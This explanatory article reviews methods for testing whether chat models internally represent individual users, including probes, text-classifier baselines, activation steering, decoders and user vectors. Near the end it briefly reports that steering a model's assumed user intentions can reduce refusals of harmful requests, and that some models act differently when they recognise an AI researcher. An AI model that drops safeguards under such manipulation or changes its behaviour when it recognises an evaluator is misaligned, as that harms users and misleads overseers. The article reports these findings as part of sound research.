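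To measure the individual gain in conversation, a tester could have the assistant write one plan from Ana's stored history and another from Clara's, then ask Ana which she prefers without telling her which is which. If people tested this way choose the plan from their own history much more than half the time, the assistant is using something that distinguishes them from others in their group. The request for each plan should not mention the history or ask for personal treatment, because the test is meant to show what the assistant does unprompted.

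### A network that represents each agent separately

Language models were not designed to keep a separate representation of each user, but some systems have a component for this purpose. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes ToMnet, a neural network that predicts the behaviour of other programs, or agents, in simple grid worlds. Some agents moved at random, some followed fixed algorithms, and others had learned their behaviour by trial and error.

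*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes the three parts of ToMnet. The character net converts an agent's past behaviour into a list of numbers. The mental state net does the same for the agent's behaviour so far in the current episode. The prediction net combines the two lists with the current situation to predict what the agent will do next. ToMnet also passed a version of the Sally-Anne test, which checks whether an observer recognises that someone can hold a false belief, such as thinking an object is still where they left it after another person has moved it.

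Training on many agents gives ToMnet general expectations about how agents behave, and a few observations of a new agent then make its predictions more specific. The general expectations resemble a group baseline, while the character net's output can record how one agent differs from the rest. A tester could measure how much information about the individual improves predictions by replacing this output with the one for another agent of the same type. If the predictions got no worse, ToMnet would be representing only the type, even though it computes a separate list of numbers for every agent. That would not necessarily be a fault, because two agents that follow the same algorithm may have no individual differences to represent.

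## Reading information about the person from internal activations

In ToMnet, a tester knows where to look for information about one agent. In a language model, any information about Ana is mixed in with activations that also encode her request and the grammar of her sentences. Testers usually search for it by training a probe.

### How to train a probe

A tester might want to know whether a model's activations carry information about whether the user has an injured knee. The tester needs many conversations labelled "injured" or "healthy", and access to the model's activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes activations for every token at every layer. The tester runs the model on each conversation and records the activations at one layer and one token, often the last. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chat model that Meta released in 2023, this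 gives 5,120 numbers per conversation.

The probe multiplies each number x by a weight w, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

For example, a probe on an invented model with only two activations might have weights 1.5 and −2. If Ana's conversation produces the activations 2 and 0.5, the weighted sum is 2 and the probe gives an 88% probability that she is injured. If Ben's produces 0.2 and 1, the sum is −1.7 and the probability is 15%. Training adjusts the weights to bring the probabilities as close as possible to the labels. For an attribute with several categories, the tester can train one probe per category and choose the category with the highest probability.

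A probe with 5,120 weights can almost always sort a couple of thousand conversations perfectly, even if the labels are random. Its accuracy on the training conversations is therefore worthless as evidence, and the tester has to measure it on conversations the probe has not seen. The tester usually repeats this for every layer, since a property may be easier to read at some layers than at others. Reporting only the best layer slightly overstates the probe's accuracy. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes for authorship, avoids this in its comparisons between models by always reporting the layer two thirds of the way through the network.

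Probes are kept simple because a more powerful classifier could learn to work out the property itself, and its success would then be little evidence of what the model had computed.

### The study behind TalkTuner

The best-known evidence that chatbots have user models comes from *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, in which Chen, Wu and colleagues trained the probes for TalkTuner. They found no suitable set of real conversations with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write both sides of 13,900 conversations. Each prompt specified the imagined user's age group, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status, which the conversation had to reflect.

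Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on Llama-2-Chat-13B. For the reading probes, they added the beginning of a chatbot message, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last token, where the model is about to name a gender. For the control probes, they recorded the activations at the end of the user's last message, where the model is about to answer an ordinary request.

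The researchers then tested whether what the probes had found affects the model's answers. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They added a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations in ten layers, once for each of two contrasting users, such as an older adult and an adolescent. They then asked GPT-4 to match each answer to the right user.

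| Attribute | Conversations | Accuracy, reading probe | Accuracy, control probe | Answers changed as intended, reading probe | Answers changed as intended, control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4,000 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 2,400 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 4,500 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 3,000 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 93% | 97% |

Guessing would produce even the lowest success rate, 24 questions out of 30, less than once in 1,000 attempts. Some of the changes were disturbing. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after an intervention towards low socioeconomic status it claimed there were no direct flights.

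The control probes were slightly less accurate at reading every attribute but better at changing the answers. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses the pattern the probe has found. The interventions also may not have changed the model's estimate of the user's attributes. Adding the weights for "older adult", for example, could just make the model write about old age, and GPT-4 would probably still match the answer to the right user.

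Chen and colleagues also applied the gender probes, without retraining, to comments by 3,044 real Reddit users. Averaged over men and women, accuracy was 0.85 for the reading probe and 0.70 for the control probe. The reading probe's added sentence asks the model to guess the user's gender, so some of what the probe detects may be an inference that the model makes only when it has to complete that sentence. A user model that shapes ordinary answers should be present without it.

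In the other test, 19 people talked to TalkTuner, and after six turns the dashboard was right about their age group, gender and education 78% of the time on average. However, all 19 had a university degree, 11 were women, and 17 were between 18 and 34. If the other two were under 65, always guessing "adult, female, college-educated" would have been right 86% of the time.

In this study, the chatbot suggested dresses to a man who asked what to wear to a party, and the dashboard showed that the probe had classified him as female. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, in which the probe was wrong about the person but matched what the chatbot did. We would expect this if the probe were reading the chatbot's false model of the user, but the same words in the conversation could also have misled the probe and the chatbot independently.

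### What wording alone predicts

The prompts that produced the 13,900 conversations came close to telling the role-playing models to reveal the labels. Some age prompts allowed the imagined user to give their age as a number, and some education prompts suggested mentioning a diploma. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg therefore asks how well one could predict the same attributes without the model.

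Garg's text floor is the accuracy of a classifier that receives only counts of words, pairs of adjacent words, and sequences of two to four characters. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes how such classifiers turn each text into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. Each number records how often the word occurs, with rare words counting for more than common ones. The classifier learns a weight for each word, as a probe does for each activation. Its only information about language comes from the labelled examples.

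| Attribute | Text floor (95% interval) | Floor from the user's messages alone | Floor trained on GPT-3.5's conversations, tested on Llama's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.98 | No Llama conversations |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Every reading probe's accuracy lies within the interval for the floor, and every control probe scores below the floor. The middle column shows that the clues are in what the imagined users write, not in the assistant's replies. The last column suggests that some clues have nothing to do with users. The classifier had partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes when it plays a woman, which helped less when Llama played her.

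Chen and colleagues noted that their probes became more accurate at deeper layers, and took this as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text. This argument is weak, because accuracy would rise with depth even if the layers merely copied earlier words forward. The reading probe always reads the activations at the word "is", which are the same for every user before the first layer. Information about the conversation can reach that position only as the layers move it there from earlier words.

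Llama-2-Chat may still have a user model. Even if it represented every user's gender perfectly, the probes could score at most a few points above the text floor, because the floor is already so high. Garg therefore concludes that the accuracies can neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user's attributes. The text floor does not affect the separate evidence from the interventions.

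The Reddit result is probably better evidence than the accuracies on synthetic conversations. The text classifier for gender scored 0.95 on GPT-3.5's conversations but only 0.76 when applied to Llama's, so it would probably do even worse on comments by real people. The probe was still 0.85 accurate on those comments, so it had probably learned something less tied to wording. But Garg's floors cover only the synthetic conversations, so this is a guess.

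The floor measures how much information about Ana a simple classifier can learn to extract from the text, which may be less than the text contains. A probe on the model's activations can therefore beat the floor, even though no computation on the text can add information about her that the text lacks. When it does, the difference comes from the model, which may have learned in training that a certain phrase is typical of retired people, or may have combined clues from several messages.

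### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg turns this comparison into a score. The ceiling is the best accuracy that anyone could reach from the full input, and the headroom is the distance between floor and ceiling. The normalized score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score of 0 means that the probe does no better than the text classifier, and a score of 1 means that it does as well as anything could. For gender, the reading probe has an accuracy of 0.94, the floor is 0.92, and Garg sets the ceiling to 1, so the score is

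(0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

With unrounded accuracies, Garg gets 0.27.

The gender score does not show that a quarter of the available information about gender comes from the model, because the headroom is only 0.08 and small changes in the floor or the probe's accuracy change the score a lot. If the true floor is 0.89, the bottom of its interval, the score is 0.45, and if it is 0.94, the top, the score is 0. The probe's accuracy is also uncertain by about 2 percentage points in either direction, because it was measured on only 480 conversations. For education, where the headroom is 0.03, the reading probe scores −0.24 and the control probe −1.17, although both are within four percentage points of the floor. Garg advises comparing the raw accuracies in such cases.

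The ceiling is another source of error. GPT-4 agreed with the assigned gender in 93% of the conversations, so it may be impossible to infer the label from some of them. If the true ceiling were 0.96 instead of 1, the gender score would double to 0.5. Garg sets the ceiling to 1 when it can't be estimated, because this can only lower a positive score.

Activations can add information even when the score is negative, because they may have lost some details of the wording and gained something else. The tester can check whether a classifier trained on both the text and the activations outperforms one trained on the text alone.

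Headroom can disappear when the wording reveals the answer, as when Ana writes that she is 58, because this raises the floor to the level of the ceiling. It can also disappear when the input contains too little information about the person, as when all Ana has ever sent is 17 × 23, because this lowers the ceiling to the level of the floor. In the second case, a probe will fail however well the model understands people.

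Garg demonstrates the second case with small networks that learned to combine the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. The probe predicted the total precision of the studies, and its score was the share of the variation in precision that it explained. When the data became noisier, the score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. The normalized score was 0.78 before and 0.82 after, so the networks were extracting about as much of the available information as before. A tester who finds that a probe for Ana's injury works worse on short conversations than on long ones should check whether the ceiling is also lower for short conversations before concluding that the model represents the injury less well in them.

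### Probes that wording cannot explain

Comparison with a text classifier does not discredit every probe. Garg also re-examines Marks and Tegmark's 2023 probes, which use a model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. Some of the statements compared two numbers. A text classifier scored 0.97 to 0.99 on these, so a probe trained and tested on them provides very little evidence.

Marks and Tegmark also trained a probe on the number comparisons and tested it on statements about the English meanings of Spanish words. The probe's accuracy was 0.97. A text classifier that made the same move scored 0.49, no better than a coin toss, since what it had learned about the wording of numbers was useless for translations. The normalized score is

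(0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94

and it hardly depends on the exact floor. Across the floor's whole interval, from 0.44 to 0.55, the score stays between 0.93 and 0.95. The accuracy of 0.97 is the same as that of TalkTuner's reading probe for socioeconomic status, but it is much stronger evidence, because the two sets of statements have almost no wording in common that could give away the answer.

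Another of Garg's cases shows that a probe can fail because the tester chose the wrong labels. Othello is a board game in which placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs to one's own colour. Researchers trained a network on lists of moves and then probed it for the state of the board. A text floor that records who placed each disc, but ignores flips, gets 80% of the squares right. A linear probe for "black", "white" or "empty" reached only 74%. When the labels were changed to "mine", "theirs" or "empty", relative to the player about to move, a linear probe reached 99%, compared with a floor of 81%. The network did keep track of the flips, but it represented the discs by whose turn it was instead of by colour.

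A chat assistant may likewise represent Ana's knee in terms the tester did not think of, such as "avoid impact" instead of "injured". A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

### A recommender whose user groups follow wording

A tester can also check whether the activations fall into groups, without choosing labels first. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) did this in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, using a film recommender that Ramos and colleagues had designed. One language model summarises a user's reviews in a short English profile, and a second uses the profile to predict the user's rating of a film. The design is appealing because users can read and correct their own profiles.

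The second model's activations formed clearly separated groups of profiles, which looked like types of film fan. Mamie and van den Bergh compared these groups with the genre that dominated each person's actual reviews, for 1,500 users. They used the adjusted Rand index, which measures how consistently two groupings place each pair of users together or apart. The score was 0.0008, on a scale where identical groupings score 1 and random ones average 0. Romance fans made up between 46% and 59% of every group, compared with 53% of all users.

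The groups reflected the vocabulary of the profiles rather than the users' tastes. A probe trained directly on the users' favourite genres did little better, with an accuracy of 0.449. Always answering "romance" would have scored 0.530, and a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.406. This may be partly because the profiles, which are summaries, left out the users' tastes. Training a text classifier on the profiles would help to test this, because if it could predict the favourite genres when the probe could not, the profiles must have contained that information.

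Mamie and van den Bergh then pushed the activations from "romance" towards "crime". The probability that a probe assigned to "crime" rose from 6% to 100%, but this was partly inevitable, since they had added the difference that the probe measures. The predicted ratings of crime films fell slightly, from 3.999 to 3.984 on average, and their average rank among 330 films moved by at most 0.2 places.

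The recommender had hardly any model of taste to change. Given a film that a user had liked and 99 films the user had never reviewed, the version that received titles and descriptions ranked the liked film no better than chance. Ranking the films by popularity did much better. The profile accounted for almost half of the variation in predicted ratings, but mostly by raising or lowering a user's predicted ratings for all films alike. The model seems to have represented roughly how generous a rater the profile described. Mamie and van den Bergh attribute the lack of a taste model to the training, in which the model learned to predict ratings only for films that people had chosen to watch, so it never had to learn which films a person would avoid.

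A probe can also detect information that a model does not use. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a probe on a small Llama model classified the name at the end of a message as male or female with an accuracy of up to 0.717, but the names had no effect on the model's outputs.

### A checklist for probing a user model

1. Choose labels that the wording does not give away. The text has to reveal the fact somehow, but it should take more than counting words to find it. Compare "My knee is injured but my brother's is fine" with "My knee is fine but my brother's is injured". Both sentences contain exactly the same words, so a classifier that counts single words must score 50%, while a model that represents whose knee it is could tell them apart. For less explicit cues, the tester can keep the topic constant. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses sets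 of dialogues that follow the same scenario and differ only in whether the user drops hints about race, gender or age, such as a food or a hobby. The hints themselves are still words, however, so it would be wise to train the probe on foods and test it on hobbies.

2. Compute a text floor, using the same training and test conversations as for the probe. One classifier is not enough, because a better one might raise the floor. *Represented but misread* uses four baselines, including one based on features such as text length and punctuation, and one based on the average of the numbers that stand for each token before the network has processed them. A harder check is to write test items whose wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this with 220 requests, in a study of whether activations reveal what abilities a request calls for. The probes classified 60% of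 these requests correctly on all three of the study's scales, compared with 36% to 39% for the text classifiers.

3. Test the probe on new data, and move the text classifier to the same data for comparison. Synthetic conversations are convenient for training but a poor final test. Probes trained on explicit cues scored 0.98 to 0.99 on such cues but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, on a scale where 1 is perfect, according to Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. Training on real conversations does not guarantee success either. In their study of conversation topics, Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on real users' self-reported demographics, and even the best scored only about 0.7 on a similar scale when choosing between two equally common groups.

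4. Probe for facts about individuals as well as groups. A probe for age can't separate Ana from Clara, but a probe for the injured knee can, if the test set includes many such pairs in which only one person is injured. Probing for identity itself, by training a classifier to recognise Ana's conversations among other people's, is riskier because people have verbal habits. Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026), in *PromptPrint*, found that they could identify people from their prompts mainly by their choice of words, and much less well once the prompts had been paraphrased. Recurring subjects may help too. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, could link at least one anonymous conversation to its author for 50% to 75% of users in one dataset, SWE-Chat, but for at most 10% in another, WildChat. A probe for identity therefore needs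 a text floor as much as a probe for gender does, and the conversations it has to tell apart should cover the same topics.

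## Intervening on the representation to see whether behaviour changes

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) points out that finding information in a model with a probe is not evidence for or against the model using that information. To test whether the model uses it, a tester has to change the information inside the model, keep the conversation the same, and see whether the model's answer changes.

### How information can be present but unused

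A fact from an early message may matter to a question ten messages later, so a model does better if it keeps many facts available. Most of them will be irrelevant to any one request.

Here is an invented network with two activations. The first, x₁, is 1 for users with an injured knee and 0 for everyone else. The second, x₂, is 1 for beginners and 0 for experienced runners. The later layers set the weekly distance in kilometres to

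24 − 12x₂

Ana is an injured beginner, so both her activations are 1 and her plan is for 12 km. A probe can read her injury perfectly from x₁. But changing x₁ to 0 leaves her plan at 12 km, because the later layers don't use x₁.

An intervention can also mislead. Suppose that 80% of the injured users in the tester's data are beginners, compared with 30% of the healthy ones. The average activations are then (1, 0.8) for injured users and (0, 0.3) for healthy users, a difference of (1, 0.5). A tester who subtracts this difference from Ana's activations gets (0, 0.5), and her plan grows from 12 to 18 km. The whole change comes from x₂, which is about experience, even though the result makes the network seem to have been using her injury.

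Real models can also contain information that seems to have little effect on their behaviour. People who have lost money tend to take more risks while the loss exists only on paper than after they have settled it. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for this effect in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. They used 756 matched pairs of prompts to find the average difference in activations between paper and settled outcomes. This difference also separated the two kinds of outcome in new prompts. They then shifted the activations in both directions along it while the model chose a bet of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in the bet was zero at every strength, and the average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs whichever direction they used.

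Walsh and Barkett conclude that a readable representation need not control behaviour, but their intervention may have been too weak. In a further check with a similar direction, they asked the model to label each outcome as paper or realized, the distinction they were trying to change. A push towards "realized" raised the share of that label only from 14% to 20%. If the intervention barely changed how the model classified the outcomes, the unchanged bets are poor evidence that the model ignores the classification.

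Steering a model's internal representation can also help it use information that it normally underuses. According to the forum post *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, Llama-3.2-3B encodes its users' ages but is poor at stating them or acting on them. Steering the model towards a user's real age group improved both.

### Removing, swapping and adding information

There are three common ways to intervene. Removal deletes the part of the activations that lies along some direction v, which the tester scales to length 1:

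h′ = h − (v·h)v

Here h is the list of activations, and v·h is the sum of the products of matching entries in v and h. If h is (3, 1) and v is (0.8, 0.6), then v·h is 3 and h′ is (0.6, −0.8). Since v·h′ is 0 for every user, a probe that reads only this direction can no longer tell users apart.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes a fuller test that is easy to apply to Ana's case. The tester first checks that the activations contain information about her knee, then removes it. If the model uses that information, her plan should get worse by more than it does when the tester removes an equal amount of random information, and it should recover when the tester puts the information about her knee back. Removal can miss a representation that the model uses, because a second copy may remain in another direction or layer.

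Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. A tester could record the activations for Ana, insert them while the model answers Ben, and see whether Ben gets the gentler plan. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that removal tests whether information matters to the output, while patching tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Copying all of Ana's activations would also copy everything else the model represents about her, so the tester has to copy as little as possible.

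Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activations, as in the TalkTuner study. It is easy to overdo, because a large enough multiple produces activations that no real conversation would.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) evaluates interventions by their completeness (how thoroughly they change the target property) and their selectivity (how little they change anything else). Walsh and Barkett's steering was probably incomplete. The subtraction that lengthened Ana's plan was complete but not selective.

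### Revealed beliefs

A tester who changes a model's representation of a user also needs to measure whether the change worked. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a study by the research organisation Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) do this with what they call revealed beliefs, the assumptions about the user that show in the model's answers. If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, a model that answers in euros is treating the user as someone from France, whether or not that is true. The user's real attributes can't show whether the change worked, because the model may have been wrong about them from the start.

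To find a revealed belief, they add a follow-up question whose answer depends on the attribute. Asking where to renew a driving licence can reveal an assumption about nationality, and asking what to wear to a friend's wedding can reveal one about gender. The model answers several times. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, then estimates the probability that each answer assumes each possible value, with "none of the above" as an option. The revealed belief is the value with the highest average probability. For Ana, the follow-up questions might be about shoes, stairs and squash. If GPT-4.1-mini estimates probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 that the answers assume a bad knee, the average is 0.6.

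Choi and colleagues set two requirements for any method meant to read a user model. Consistency means that the reading matches the revealed belief. Control means that when a tester changes the reading by changing the activations, the model's answers change in the same way. A wall thermometer meets only the first requirement, because its reading matches the room's temperature but warming its bulb does not warm the room.

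They admit that a method could meet both requirements without finding the model's "true" representation of the user, and that there may be no such thing. They think that predicting what the model will do, including after interventions, is enough for most purposes.

### A decoder that reads the user model

Choi and colleagues studied the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They used the method from *LatentQA* (2024) to train a decoder rather than a probe for each attribute. The decoder is a language model that answers questions in plain English about another model's activations. It starts as a copy of the model under study and receives the recorded activations in place of a row of question marks, followed by a question such as what the model assumes about the user's gender.

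For training, they wrote instructions that stated one of 80 user attributes, such as "someone who fits in exercise a few times each month", and paired them with questions to which the attribute mattered, such as how many calories to eat. They kept only the pairs for which the revealed belief matched the instruction and the match was more likely with the instruction than without it, because the model assumes some attributes by default, such as that users live in the United States. This left about 79,000 pairs for the smaller model and 110,000 for the larger one. The decoder received activations only from the user's question, so that it could not read the instruction.

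The most important test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations with people who had also filled in a survey about themselves. The smaller model's decoder identified the user's gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a probe trained on the users' real genders did. One would expect this if the decoder were reading the model's assumptions, including the mistaken ones.

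The decoder and the model might also agree because they share stereotypes, which is likely since the decoder began as a copy of the model. The decoder might detect from the activations that a conversation is about household budgets and then guess "female", as the model does when it answers the follow-up question. The two would then agree even if the activations contained the topic but no assumption about gender. Choi and colleagues compared the decoder with probes and direct questions, but not with a classifier trained to predict the revealed beliefs from the wording. This text floor would help to show how much of the agreement the topic explains.

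The revealed beliefs also depended on the follow-up question. When Choi and colleagues asked for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. They found only two questions that worked on PRISM, one asking for an invented Wikipedia summary of the user and the other for an invented obituary. They kept only the conversations for which both answers implied the same gender. Neither question worked for the larger model, and they found no question that worked for other attributes.

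For the larger model, Choi and colleagues therefore compared the decoder only with the users' real genders. Its accuracy was 0.47, compared with 0.26 when the model was asked an open question and 0.06 when it was asked a multiple-choice question. Ignorance alone can't explain the 0.06, because choosing at random from three options would give about 0.33. The model was probably avoiding the two common answers. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking directly may become less reliable as models become more capable. But the decoder also did badly. If nearly all users are men or women, always naming the more common gender would be right at least about half the time.

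### A decoder can read well and fail to steer

To test whether the representation affects behaviour, Choi and colleagues changed the model's activations in 20 small steps. Each step made the decoder more likely to give a chosen answer, such as "male" for a user whom the model had treated as female. They then put the changed activations back into the model and checked its answers.

Two decoders were compared on the smaller model, one using a single middle layer and the other using all layers. Neither was clearly better at reading the representation, but only changes made with the all-layer decoder usually shifted the model's answers to the intended value. Changes made with the single-layer decoder shifted that decoder's reading as intended but had much less effect on the model's answers.

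The procedure searches for an edit that changes the decoder's answer, so that change is not evidence of success. The edit may exploit a quirk of the decoder that the model's own later layers do not use. Editing a single layer may also come too late, because earlier layers have already passed the original information on to the words that follow. Using every layer is not sufficient either, since another decoder that used a different set of activations from each layer read about as well as the all-layer decoder but could not steer. A decoder trained on LatentQA's more general data read the conversations in the steering test almost perfectly, but steered worse than the one trained on user attributes.

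Choi and colleagues also changed the model without using the decoder. They traced which neurons (the network's individual computing units) led the model to name a particular country as the user's, and found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. When they raised the activity of the France neurons, the model became more likely to write "France" in an invented biography of the user, even though the user's message had not changed. The decoders' readings changed along with the model's answers, although the decoders had not been trained on such interventions.

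This is better evidence than the 73% agreement on PRISM, because the wording of the conversation stayed fixed and something other than the decoder determined what to change. But it concerns countries in short, artificial messages, so the decoder may still have been guessing gender from topics in the real conversations.

### Training a user vector for reading and writing

Holmov and colleagues made control part of the training itself. Their method, Belief Self-Distillation, uses two copies of the same language model. One copy reads a conversation. The other sees only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as whether the user's income is low, middle or high. The method compresses the first copy's activations h₁ at one layer into a short list of numbers v, expands v again, and adds the result to the second copy's activations h₂:

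v = Ah₁

h₂′ = h₂ + Bv

Training adjusts only A and B, until the second copy answers as the model does when it has both the conversation and the question. All the second copy's information about this user has to pass through v, which Holmov and colleagues call the user vector. This vector has 128 numbers, compared with 4,096 activations at that layer in Llama-3.1-8B.

They trained the method on about 50,000 texts, many of them real conversations, and 13 attributes. The user vector kept nearly all the information about these attributes that a probe could read from the full activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes scored 0.67 on the vector and 0.70 on the activations, on a scale where guessing scores about 0.34 and a perfect score is 1.

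To test whether user vectors can change the model's behaviour, they took 86 pairs of values, such as "male" and "female", and subtracted the average user vector for one value from the average for the other. They added this difference to the model's activations and measured the flip rate, the share of multiple-choice answers that changed. For comparison, they repeated the test with random directions and with differences between raw activations.

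| Model | User vector | Raw activations | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The comparison with raw activations favours the user vector, because training had adjusted B specifically to change the answers to these questions. Holmov and colleagues found that, on Llama, the learned B did better than a random one for 85 of the 86 pairs. But this shows only that they had found an effective place to insert information about a user. The model might not use the same place when it writes a training plan.

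Evidence from other kinds of output is therefore important. Holmov and colleagues give a few examples, such as changes in the sex of a story's protagonist and in a film recommendation. They also found that changing what the model assumes about a user's intentions can make it refuse harmful requests less often.

The interventions were not very selective. When Holmov and colleagues changed one attribute in Llama, 37% of the answers about the other 12 also changed, or about four or five attributes each time. Some of this may be reasonable, since a model that revises its estimate of someone's income might also revise its estimate of their education. But if Ana's plan changed after such an intervention, a tester could not be sure which attribute was responsible.

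On Llama, probes trained on explicit statements about the user scored 0.99 on such statements but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Holmov and colleagues argue that the score fell because the two produce different representations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on explicit statements. However, the explicit statements used only four fixed phrasings for each value, and the same four appeared in training and testing. The probes that scored 0.99 may therefore have learned to recognise particular sentences, which would also explain the fall to 0.43 without two different representations of the user.

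### Controls for an intervention

A random change of equal size shows how much of an effect would come from any disturbance to the model. This control matters most for a sensitive model such as Qwen3-8B, where random directions flipped 27% of answers. But it is a weak control, because a random direction causes little change along the directions the model uses. With 4,096 activations, a random direction of length 1 typically has a component of only about 1/64 along any particular direction. Changing an unrelated attribute is a harder test, because that direction also represents something in the model.

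| Control | What the tester does | Result that would count against use of Ana's injury |
|---|---|---|
| Random change | Adds a random direction of equal size | Her plan changes about as much |
| Unrelated attribute | Changes her city from Lisbon to Oslo in the same way | Her plan changes about as much |
| Leakage | Changes the injury, then asks about her age and experience | These answers change too, and could explain the new plan |
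| Reversal | Pushes towards "injured" and then towards "healthy" | Her plan changes in the same direction both times |
| Open-ended output | Asks for plans and advice without answer options | Only multiple-choice answers change |

Steering can change a model's multiple-choice answers for reasons unrelated to their meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a steering direction from questions in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then kept the direction fixed and reassigned the letters. With the original letters, steering raised the model's preference for the intended answer by 4.63 on a logarithmic scale. Across five reassignments, the effect on the original letters stayed between 3.00 and 4.13, while the effect on the intended meanings ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. Steering had largely made the model favour a letter. On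 another dataset, the meaning mattered more than the letter. Holmov and colleagues reduced the risk of confusing the two by rotating the answer options so that each value appeared next to every letter.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le used an open-ended task, asking the model to recommend five films after each of their matched dialogues, which either contained hints about the user or did not. They measured how much the hints changed the model's activations and how much they changed the films it recommended. In the conditions with the clearest effects, the two measures had correlations of up to 0.87.

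A correlation like this is not enough to show use. In Walsh and Barkett's study, prompts that scored higher on the paper-or-settled direction also led to larger bets, by 84 francs per standard deviation, but the difference fell to 5 francs after they allowed for the type of prompt. Yan and colleagues therefore intervened as well, with a version of the removal formula that has an adjustable strength α:

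h′ = h − α(v·h)v

When α is 1, this removes the component along v. Many of their main results use an α of 5, which multiplies the component by 1 − 5 = −4, reversing it and making it four times as large. With h = (3, 1) and v = (0.8, 0.6), the component goes from 3 to −12. A change in the recommended films then shows that the direction can influence recommendations, but not that the model was relying on it at its normal strength.

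At this strength, the intervention on Qwen3-8B lowered the share of films associated with the hinted race by 0.128 in dialogues that also hinted at age, which is about two fewer such films in every three lists of five. Intervening along a random direction changed the share by 0.001. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 points, so the drop in share was not simply the result of broad damage to the model.

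The interventions were again not very selective. In seven of 18 tests on dialogues with two kinds of hint, the intervention significantly reduced the share of films associated with the hint it targeted, but the share associated with the other hint stayed unchanged in only three of those seven. On Mistral-7B, for example, an intervention on gender lowered the share of films associated with gender by 0.169 and changed the share associated with race by 0.004. On Qwen3-8B, the shares for race and age both fell, by 0.130 and 0.104. Yan and colleagues chose the intervention strength that most reduced the targeted films in each test, which makes the reductions somewhat larger than they would be at a strength fixed in advance.

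The open-ended task also doesn't show what the direction represents. A user who mentions a Kwanzaa celebration may get different films because the model treats the user as Black, or because it continues with the topic of Kwanzaa. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between these explanations and do not claim that the model infers anyone's identity.

### From group attributes to one person

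These interventions mostly concern attributes that many people share. Holmov and colleagues' 13 attributes include gender, continent, income, trust in AI and emotional state. Together they allow about 2.8 million combinations. Even if every combination were equally common, some 2,900 of the world's eight billion people would share each one. The user vector might contain more specific information, but the training didn't encourage this, since every question was about one of the 13 attributes.

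The vectors are also very similar to one another. Their average cosine similarity to the central vector is 0.89 to 0.92 (1 means the same direction), so only about a fifth of a typical vector's squared length is specific to the user (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). Holmov and colleagues call the central vector the default user. In all three models, probes classify this user as male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned, though with high confidence only for the good intentions. The remaining fifth still matters because it contains the differences between users, but the similarity means that an intervention can make a large change to one attribute of an otherwise generic user.

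Decoders can in principle answer questions about more specific facts, because the tester writes the question in words. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) reports that a later kind of decoder, trained partly on Choi and colleagues' data, identifies user attributes accurately and improves with more training. But that data was built around 80 predefined attributes with 3 to 20 values each, so good results on it do not show that a decoder can find a fact that is unusual or unique to one user.

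Behavioural work has come closer to studying individual users. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *user awareness in frontier models* that some models behave differently when they recognise a specific AI researcher, for example by expressing less confidence about their own behaviour. A model could not recognise most users, so what it represents about them has to come from the conversation or stored notes.

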